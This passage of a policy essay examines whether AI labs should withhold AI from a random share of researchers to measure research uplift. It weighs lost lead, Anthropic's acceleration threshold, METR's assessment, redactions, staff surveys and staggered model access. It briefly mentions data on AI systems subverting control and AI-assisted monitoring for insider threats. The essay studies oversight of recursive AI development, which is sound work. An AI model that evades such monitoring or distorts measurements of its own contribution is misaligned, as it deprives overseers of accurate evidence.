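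Researchers who direct many AI agents make the loss of work less predictable. Suppose one person's agents do a tenth of a lab's research. If the lab randomly draws a new 5% of its staff each month to work without AI, it has a 46% chance of drawing this person at least once in a year and losing a tenth of that month's research. On average the lab still loses no more than 5% of its labor, but managers remember the bad month and would want to exempt people like this. The trial would then miss the people for whom AI does the most. Handing the agents to a colleague for the month would reduce the loss, if a colleague could run them.

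A resignation slows the lab more than withholding AI from one researcher does, because the lab loses the researcher's own work as well as the AI's help. At an uplift of 9, each 1% of research staff who leave would set the lab back about a day and a half a year. If a 5% program drove away another 5% of the staff, the lab would lose around two weeks a year in total, and its lead would shrink further if they joined a rival. How many would leave is unknown. Developers' reluctance to work without AI was enough to spoil METR's second trial, but they were declining tasks in a study, which is much easier than leaving a job. METR (2026) has since surveyed people about what it would take for them to give up their AI tools, but the question was hypothetical. People might also stay and secretly use AI anyway, which would preserve the lab's speed but ruin its measurement.

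### A week against the size of the lead

Whether losing a week matters depends on how far apart the labs are. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to mid-2026. At that pace, gaining one point takes about 26 days, so a 5% program would set a lab back by about a quarter of a point a year.

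Leads at the top are often not much bigger than that. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, it led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress. Each score was uncertain by roughly three points either way, or more than two months of progress, so the index could not reliably show which model was better, let alone the effect of a withholding program.

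The order then changed repeatedly during the fall. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI was two points ahead of Anthropic. By October 23 the two companies were tied for first place, with Google close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On November 11 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was reported to have a record score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Two weeks later Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that OpenAI had matched that score.

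The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that models stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks and that the top model had changed 17 times since February 2024. Those figures are for models, and a lab often replaces its own top model. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI held first place from December 2025 to June 2026 with four models in a row. A lab's lead can therefore last for months even when each of its models leads for only a few weeks.

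Public scores are also an imperfect guide to the lead a lab's managers care about. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that progress becomes visible only when a lab launches a model, so the measured gap depends heavily on which two launches one compares, and fitting a smooth line to each side works better. Labs have unreleased models too, and know more about their own than about their rivals'.

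A week is a small loss against more distant rivals. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A year of a 5% program would use up about a twentieth of even the smallest gap. A lab that worries mainly about China could accept the program much more easily than one that worries about a close American rival.

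Suppose two labs are level, and the rival's next comparable model is equally likely to arrive on any day from seven weeks before the lab's own to seven weeks after. A delay of six or seven days in that 98-day window has a 6% to 7% chance of changing which lab comes first. In the earlier example, being ahead was worth 40 points and the results were worth 1 point more than the direct loss from delay. The expected loss from falling behind is then about 2.5 to 3 points, so the lab stops withholding. With a withheld share of 1%, the chance is just over 1% and the expected loss is about half a point, so the lab keeps withholding whatever its rival does. It would break even at a share of about 2%. A lab might therefore escape the prisoner's dilemma by making its program smaller, although these values are invented and a smaller program may also give less useful results.

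A large lab could still learn something from a 1% program. If it had 1,000 researchers, ten would be working without AI at any time. If a typical project takes one person a month without AI, those ten would finish about 120 projects a year. Matching the precision of METR's first trial would take 64, if the projects were no noisier than METR's tasks. But if the lab assigned a whole team of ten at a time to avoid hold-ups, it would get only 12 monthly readings a year.

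## The view that the results are worth the price, and to whom

A lab will keep losing a week a year to a withholding program only if somebody needs the results. The people who want better data on AI research have not argued for a permanent program, so the argument that somebody needs them is a reconstruction. It is based on decisions that labs and others already have to make, starting with how a lab spends its money.

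### What a lab could do with the number

Labs divide their research budgets among staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI agents. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic had $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power, and its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. Much of that computing power will serve customers, but if knowing how much AI adds to research let Anthropic save a thousandth of the total, it would gain nearly $900 million. A week's revenue is about $1.3 billion, and a lab that releases its models a week late loses only part of that because it keeps selling the old ones. So the savings could plausibly cover the revenue lost to the delay, leaving aside the harm of falling behind a rival.

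Budget decisions are about using a little more or a little less AI, but a withholding program compares AI with none. Suppose a lab gives a fifth of its research chips to agents and gets a labor uplift of 4. Doubling the agents' share would take away a quarter of the chips left for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, the change speeds up research only if it raises the uplift above 5.3. A trial that measured an uplift of 4 wouldn't show whether that would happen, and nobody would switch the agents off at that uplift. Giving some researchers half the usual budget for agents would teach the lab more and slow it down less. A manager who cared only about the budget would probably choose that trial over full withholding.

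### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

A safety framework can give a lab a better reason to make the full comparison. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in July 2026, the company reaches its threshold for automated AI research if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if progress undergoes what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration".

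For that, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

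Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple over some period, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain over the same period would be 81-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from insiders, including AI systems. It also plans to test its models' behavior more systematically and have outside experts review its reports on this work.

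For most of the fall, it was unclear whether Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The public version of its August risk report acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they hadn't.

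METR's wider assessment, published the same day, made a crossing by October look more likely. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the threshold was well within the margin of error. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Cotra, who had no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

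*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filings for Anthropic's stock market listing and shows that the company's account changed over two weeks. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it acknowledged that this had happened before, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the judgment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true, since one was about a single model and the other was about where the company's research was heading. Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected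 from them.

### What a trial could have settled

By the formula used earlier to estimate lost lead, a labor uplift of 4 implies a progress acceleration of 1.5 if research supplied half of all progress before AI, and 1.7 if it supplied two thirds. An uplift of 9 implies an acceleration of 2.0 to 2.3. If the formula is roughly right, a trial that could distinguish an uplift of 4 from one of 9 could show which side of the threshold a lab is on.

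Such a trial could be small. If research tasks were as noisy as those in METR's first trial, a lab that compared 10 tasks done without AI with 190 done with it would get an interval of roughly 2.7 to 5.9 for a true uplift of 4, and roughly 6.1 to 13 for a true uplift of 9. Research is probably noisier than fixing bugs, and if it were three times as noisy, the lab would need nine times as many tasks for the same precision. A modest trial would still narrow the range a lot, because METR's benchmark interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to an uplift of 4 to 21 if research supplied half of progress.

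A trial would also provide evidence about what caused a speedup, which benchmark scores can't. If AI was responsible for 80% of an acceleration of 1.9, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, and the formula implies an uplift between 4 and 6. A measured uplift of 2 would mean that AI explained less than a third of the speedup, and Anthropic would have to attribute the rest to its staff and chips. Since the threshold depends on AI plausibly being a substantial cause, such a result would be a strong reason to reconsider it.

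Some results would not show whether progress had doubled, though. An uplift of 7 gives an acceleration of 1.8 or 2.1, depending on what share of progress used to come from research, which withholding trials don't measure. If Cotra is right that the uplift needed to sustain doubled progress has risen to around 10, even 9 might be too low. A trial also could not have resolved whether the August figure was 1.97 or 2. At METR's level of noise, that would take about 900 tasks done without AI, however many the lab had done with it.

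Now that Anthropic has decided it met the threshold, a trial would come too late to inform that decision, but it could still test the forecast behind it. It could do so sooner than benchmarks, which show faster progress only after the research has produced better models. Anthropic has also suggested that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, and labor uplift would be an obvious candidate. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report, so a program designed to inform only one threshold could lose its purpose if that threshold were revised.

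The decision is still open at Google DeepMind, so a withholding program might be worth more there than at Anthropic. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the lab's published description of its Gemini 4 Argon model lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

### Governments

Chan and colleagues say that data on automated AI research could help policymakers decide what labs must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in the research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. The pace of progress also determines how long a government has to prepare. If a rule takes 18 months to bring into force and the pace has doubled, labs will have made three years' worth of progress at the old pace by the time the rule applies. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses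 many years of progress into months. At that pace, the rule would come far too late.

A government could use a rough estimate of how much AI speeds up research. It would prepare differently if AI sped up research by a factor of 1.2 than by a factor of 2 or 5, but the difference between 1.9 and 2.1 would hardly change its plans. The estimate could also be a few months old, since few governments act faster than that. It would have to cover several labs, or lawmakers might base rules for the whole industry on the habits of one lab.

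Governments are also the only users who could both pay for a program and, with suitable laws, compel one. The nonprofit METR, in its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), asked the US government to measure how far the leading American developers had automated their research and how much they relied on AI. There is little sign that this administration wants to go as far as ordering experiments. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

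Following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena could produce existing documents, but not the results of a trial that nobody ran. If a lab started the trial only when a government needed the answer, the government would have to wait while the lab collected the data. This is an argument for running the program before anyone is certain to use the results.

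Even people who want governments to know more don't necessarily want this measurement. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments, and the data they consider promising for it include how labs distribute their computing power and how often AI systems subvert control. They don't list randomized trials among these data, but they do recommend that companies use trials to compare how much AI helps safety research with how much it helps capabilities research. A withholding program could make that comparison by reporting results for the two kinds of research separately, and a government might care more about the difference between the two results than about either one alone.

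### Outside evaluators

An evaluator such as METR must decide whether a lab's evidence supports its conclusions about risk. METR's review of Anthropic's February report shows how weak that evidence can be. The survey's sample was small, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the report. It asked Anthropic for larger surveys and for measures that would reveal progress earlier.

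A withholding trial could meet that request, and the need for it is growing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that model abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An evaluator would want more detail than a government would, including the raw data, the tasks that people dropped and any breaches of the rules. The results would also have to cover the models under review, so a trial from two generations earlier would be of little use. A standing program would have the needed data ready. For its fall assessment, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, and still had to guess how much of the acceleration came from AI.

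METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, so it can't buy a lab's cooperation. It can't demand it either. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed a different part of the August report. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and METR expects different terms in future. Evaluators have some influence through criticism. After the February review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report, but correcting a report takes a lab far less effort than running an experiment on its own staff.

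### Investors

Investors would use the results to decide what a lab is worth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Investors who buy shares on that basis are betting that the loop works, so they would care a great deal whether AI makes researchers twice or ten times as productive, though probably not whether it makes them eight or ten times as productive. Quarterly results would be recent enough, since companies also report their finances quarterly.

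Investors' money would fund a program, but Anthropic's ordinary shareholders couldn't vote to require one, or to abolish one if they resented the lost speed. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the co-founders' company will carry 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and a trust will elect most of the directors. The company also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, which would help its directors defend the expense. In practice, investors may be content to watch revenue, which they can do without any researchers giving up AI.

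### Forecasters and rival labs

Forecasters have had trouble estimating how much AI speeds up progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's later estimate. FutureSearch gave a roughly 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its research thresholds before the end of 2027. Measuring uplift at that lab could quickly change such a forecast.

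Forecasters most need a long series of results, even rough ones. Suppose a lab's labor uplift rose from 4 to 16 in a year. If research supplied half of progress before AI, the formula predicts that progress acceleration would rise from 1.5 to 2.5. If it rose only to 1.7, something else, such as a shortage of chips or good ideas, would be holding research back, and the feared feedback loop would be much weaker than the formula implies. If it rose to 2.5 or more, the loop would be a more serious danger. A single trial can't distinguish these cases, and the need to do so is probably the best scientific argument for a permanent program. But forecasters can't compel a lab to run one, and those who work alone or at nonprofits could hardly afford to fund it.

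Rival labs have the money to pay for the results and could use them to decide how many chips to move from experiments to agents, or to judge whether the leader was about to pull far ahead. They would need the results within weeks, before the next model made them outdated. But a lab has good reason to keep such results from rivals, and Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The more valuable the results are to rivals, the less a lab acting alone will want to produce anything that might leak. A rival could offer its own results in exchange, but to get them it would also have to withhold AI from some of its researchers.

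### Whether a lab would rather not know

A lab might also avoid the measurement because either result could hurt it. A high uplift could oblige it to do the expensive security work in its safety framework, or even to delay a model if it had a significant lead. It could also embarrass the lab publicly. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, so if a trial proved that Anthropic was going faster than ever, people would ask why it hadn't slowed down. A low uplift would disappoint investors who had paid for a company that was automating its own AI research. Without a trial, the lab can call the speedup significant without giving a figure.

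The August report supports part of this suspicion, since Anthropic was more definite in public than in private about staying below two. But the company had made the estimate, written down its doubts and shown them to METR. That is evidence of reluctance to tell outsiders, and a lab that only wants to keep a result quiet can still run the trial and use the result for its own planning. Secrecy is harder for a company that sells shares to the public, because it may have to disclose a result that would matter to investors, and it could avoid this by not running the trial.

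A lab that doesn't measure AI's effect is also less protected from the duties than it seems. Anthropic's threshold applies when the company expects a doubling and AI is plausibly a substantial cause, so a lab can cross it without any trial, as Anthropic did in November. A lab that applied such a rule in good faith would have to act while still unsure. A measured uplift of 3, which implies an acceleration of about 1.4 or 1.5, might then give it grounds to wait. So a trial could help such a lab as well as hurt it if the lab is near the threshold.

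Anthropic has behaved better than the objection predicts. It invited METR in while preparing to list its shares, and in the month the company planned to go public, METR published its finding that progress had roughly doubled. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. But a high figure is good news for investors in a company that plans to have AI improve AI, so Anthropic's openness about one is weak evidence that it would be equally open about a low figure. A withholding trial could well produce a low figure, as METR's first trial did for developers who were sure that AI had made them faster.

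## The view that other measurements make withholding unnecessary

A lab can learn roughly how much AI helps its researchers without taking it away from any of them. It can track how fast its models improve, record who does the work, poll its staff and let outsiders examine the results. Nobody seems to have argued in print that such evidence makes withholding unnecessary, but what labs and evaluators did in 2026 supports a strong case that it does.

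The best argument for this view is that benchmark scores measure progress directly, so they can show whether a lab's models are improving twice as fast as before. A withholding trial measures how much more productive AI makes researchers, and converting that into a rate of AI progress requires a disputed formula. Benchmarks also reflect the work that AI agents do almost alone, which a comparison of people with and without AI mostly misses. Each new model adds a data point without slowing any researchers down.

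Withholding AI also takes far more labor than an outside assessment. METR spent about half a person-year on its fall 2026 assessment of Anthropic. At a lab with 1,000 researchers, withholding AI from 5% would leave 50 of them working without it all year. If the labor uplift were 9, that would be like losing 44 researchers. If both methods led to the same decisions, a lab in a close race would have no reason to choose withholding.

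### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR described its access to Anthropic's data as unprecedented, so its assessment is a good test of how much this kind of evidence can show. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa reports that they neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. They also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

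METR's estimate of 1.9 came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. Brinsa explains that the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

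According to Bot Mutiny, METR got a lower figure of 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and suggested that either Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The estimated acceleration also depends on the starting period, because Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If its models were improving a fifth more slowly than normal during that period, the acceleration over its normal pace would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

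Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could have concluded that there was a single jump, when the company introduced its Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models made that hard to believe and raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with one of its smaller models. A lab can therefore learn a lot from scores it already has, but outsiders who rely on public launches will learn it later.

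METR based its overall conclusion on more than the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Lorica notes that it's unclear how well this carries over to more complex work.

The evidence about causes was weaker. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Its figure of 80% for AI's part by October 2026 was a judgment, not a measurement. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff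 did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic's redactions covered most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that fact, but according to Bot Mutiny it could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) lists detailed estimates of AI's contribution to model development among the restricted material. Cotra observes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup are also missing, so readers cannot check the 80% figure.

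Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them by saying the missing details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up.

More openness would not have settled the matter, though, because even the people with the most data can't tell from the other measurements how much AI contributes. McCandlish, who could presumably see everything, wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Brinsa. METR likewise wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

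A withholding trial would provide better evidence of AI's contribution, but the public might not see that evidence either. The trial would estimate how much AI helps a lab's researchers, and Anthropic has already redacted broadly similar estimates.

An outside assessment also depends on the lab's continued cooperation. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic also declined some requests for data. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that a member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These facts make such assessments less dependable as a permanent substitute for a lab's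 own experiments, though they don't give much reason to doubt the estimate of 1.9.

### Who does the work

Another easy approach is to measure how much of the research AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this, along with how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations enough access to monitor such metrics from inside the company.

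*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks. A separate Claude model graded each task on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and leadership to full autonomy.

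By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and Claude did none of it fully autonomously. This is good evidence that the way Anthropic works changed quickly. The exact figures are less reliable, because a Claude model that rates Claude too generously could inflate every reading. An error that stayed the same from month to month would still leave the trend mostly intact.

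The 26% doesn't show how much time AI saves. Suppose the shares refer to the hours people would have needed without AI, and Claude does its 26% without taking any of their time. If AI saved no time on anything else, people would still have to work 74 of every 100 hours, and the labor uplift would be about 1.35. Now suppose people and AI collaborate on another 64%, and AI makes this part three times as fast. Only about 31 hours remain, and the uplift is 3.2. If collaboration were ten times as fast, the uplift would be about 6. The same automation figures fit all three results because the ratings don't measure how much AI speeds up shared work.

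### Asking the staff

Labs can survey researchers about that speed directly, but Anthropic's February survey gives little reason to rely on such surveys. Besides the small sample, the framing and the miscounted answer, METR criticized the survey's coarse answer options and said its own earlier research showed how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. If METR had needed to rely on what Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

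A bigger and better-worded survey would fix most of those faults, but people could still misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's May 2026 survey of AI use, respondents' median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast, and they estimated that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, which found that AI made experienced developers slower. The survey and the trial involved different people and questions, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the respondents, like the developers, couldn't see how their work would have gone without AI.

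The estimates from Anthropic's staff have grown a lot. Earlier in the year the company reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos and called it consistent with its internal experience of the model. Redwood Research published an argument that a true fourfold uplift was very unlikely. By October the estimate was about twelvefold, based on informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji about their own work with the most capable internal model. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

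An average from such a poll can be high even if most answers aren't. If nine people answer 5 and one answers 75, the average is 12. Colleagues can also see each other's votes, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may be more likely to vote. Still, 12 isn't absurd. By the formula used earlier for lost lead, an uplift of 12 would mean that AI alone had accelerated progress by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6, which is above METR's central estimate but within its interval. METR's figures, as worked out earlier, imply an uplift of 4 to 6.

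So the best evidence from outside experiments leaves a range of about 4 to 12 for one company in one month, which means people who agree that AI helps a great deal can still disagree by a factor of three about how much.

### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that the lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, although AI wrote most of the lab's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

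The 88% and Anthropic's 90% could describe the same lab, even though they sound like opposites. When a researcher steers an AI through a piece of code, Google counts the result as a change that needed a person, while Anthropic would count it as collaboration with AI. Measures that each lab designs for itself are hard to compare, even when both labs are candid.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave AI more credit. He told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their launches (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The lab released four of them between October 13 and November 18. Either the pace changed after the October report, or Kavukcuoglu was describing something that the capability index doesn't measure.

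AI could have been helping Google DeepMind a lot even while its progress was steady, by making up for ideas that were getting harder to find. Suppose that, without AI, a lab's progress would by now have slowed to 60% of its old rate, and that AI has brought it back to 100%. The lab's benchmarks would show no acceleration, even though AI was making its progress two thirds faster than it would otherwise be. The lab would be badly wrong to conclude from the steady trend that AI hardly mattered. It could also make the reverse mistake, by crediting AI with a speedup that came from a lucky discovery.

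### The question that only withholding answers

A withholding trial shows how today's research would go if the same people did the same kind of work without AI. Benchmarks, automation ratings and code counts can't show this, however precise they become, because they contain no example of the lab working today without AI. A comparison over time shows only how today differs from the past.

Researchers can try to estimate AI's effect without withholding it by measuring how fast the models are improving, subtracting what extra chips and staff can explain, and attributing the rest to AI. METR's finding about training compute removes one rival explanation. But the remainder also includes the effects of good luck, better management, a slow starting period and anything else that nobody measured, so METR could be confident that compute was not the cause and still be unsure about the 80%.

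Kwa's estimate from code output avoids subtraction but depends on assumptions about coding and research. A small trial that withheld AI from some researchers could replace several of those assumptions with an observation.

Anthropic's threshold includes comparisons with both a past rate of progress and a hypothetical current one. Benchmarks can show whether progress is twice the fastest rate the company used to sustain, but not whether it is twice the rate the company would have now without much help from AI. A withholding trial wouldn't fully answer the second question either, because it measures labor rather than progress, but it would at least provide evidence from the current year.

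### Accidental losses of access

Labs might get some of this evidence from outages of their AI tools, without deliberately withholding AI from anyone. Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers has ten outages a year, each lasting two hours. Its researchers would work 20,000 hours without AI, about as many as if the lab withheld AI for 1% of their working time. The lab could compare what its staff did in those hours with what they did at the same time in other weeks.

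Outages would be a poor way to measure AI's effect on research. Everyone loses access at once, so ten outages give the lab ten readings instead of thousands. Few research tasks start and finish within a two-hour outage, and many people will put off their coding until the tools come back, which makes AI look more valuable than it is. Outages may also coincide with heavy use or a new release, when the work is unusual. They are better for identifying which jobs stop completely without AI than for estimating how much slower the rest would go.

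A longer interruption began on June 12, 2026. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company disabled them for all users. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

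It is less clear whether Anthropic's researchers lost access. An announcement about "all users" may refer only to customers. But an order about all foreign nationals could cover the company's own foreign staff. There seems to be no public count of how many, if any, were affected, but there may have been enough of them for a comparison. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the government approved 219 people for H-1B work visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Some of them may have left or may not do research, and other foreign employees have different visas.

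If only foreign researchers lost the models, Anthropic could have controlled for lasting differences between them and their colleagues by comparing how each group's output changed after June 12. But colleagues who still had access could have run jobs for those who didn't, and a dispute with the government would have distracted everyone. Both groups would also have kept Anthropic's older models, so the company would have learned what its newest models added over 19 days, not what AI contributed in total. Anthropic hasn't publicly reported doing this analysis.

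### Making the free experiments better

A lab could get cleaner evidence by staggering its staff's access to new models, which it releases to them several times a year. It could give 90% of its researchers the model at once and make a randomly chosen 10% wait two weeks. If the new model made people 1.8 times as productive as the old one, as in METR's pilot, each delay would set the lab back by about a quarter of a day under the earlier assumptions (an uplift of 9, with research supplying half of progress). Six new models a year would reduce the lab's lead by about a day and a half, compared with six days for a 5% withholding program. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer people would refuse to take part.

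The lab could then multiply the gains. If a first model made people 1.5 times as productive as they were without AI, and its successor made them 1.8 times as productive as the first model did, the total uplift would be 2.7. The errors would also compound, but if they were independent, five steps each accurate to within a factor of 1.2 would give a total accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. A true uplift of 9 would then be measured as between 6 and 13.5. That is about as precise as a trial with ten tasks done without AI.

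This is probably the strongest argument against a permanent withholding program, but it doesn't remove the need for some withholding. The first step has to compare AI with no AI, and apparently nobody has published that comparison for researchers at a frontier lab. Multiplying the gains from each step may also give the wrong total, because people take on different work as their tools improve, and an old model's gain on last year's tasks may differ from its gain on this year's. A lab would have to check the total occasionally by withholding AI completely, but it could do that for a few weeks a year instead of all year.

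### Decisions that the cheaper evidence can support

Anthropic decided without any known withholding trial that it had crossed its own threshold, so evidence that was easier to gather was good enough for that purpose. The threshold requires only that AI be a plausible and substantial cause of the doubling, so it matters little whether AI's true share is 60% or 80%. An uplift of 5 instead of 12 would also not be a good reason to skip the security work that follows. A trial might have warned the company earlier, but its leaders would still have had to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

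At Google DeepMind, evidence gathered without withholding AI supports weaker conclusions. A steady index can't distinguish a lab that AI barely helps from one whose progress would have slowed without it. The first lab might be years from a feedback loop, while the second might need only one better model to accelerate sharply. If the company keeps reporting no significant acceleration, even a small withholding trial would make that claim much more informative.

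Governments would need the comparison if they considered slowing AI development by limiting how labs use AI in research, because they couldn't work out from a rising benchmark score how much a limit would slow progress. If a lab's labor uplift were 4, a complete ban would leave it with a quarter of its research labor and, under the same formula, reduce its overall progress by a third. If the uplift were 12, the ban would leave it with a twelfth of its research labor and reduce its progress by more than half. No government has proposed such a ban, so for now this is a reason to have the answer ready, and a lab in a close race has little reason of its own to make the comparison.

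## The view that a law or a safety framework should require it

A law that made every lab withhold AI from the same share of its research would slow rivals down together. In the two-lab game, each lab would then get the 1 point it wanted but couldn't secure alone. Nobody seems to have proposed such a law, but METR made a similar argument about measurement in general. In its 2025 response to the US government, it wrote that AI developers can't coordinate on their own to create measurement standards and get everyone to follow them. It asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead the work and wanted the standards to cover automated AI research. It also quoted Google DeepMind's warning that the lab's use of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones.

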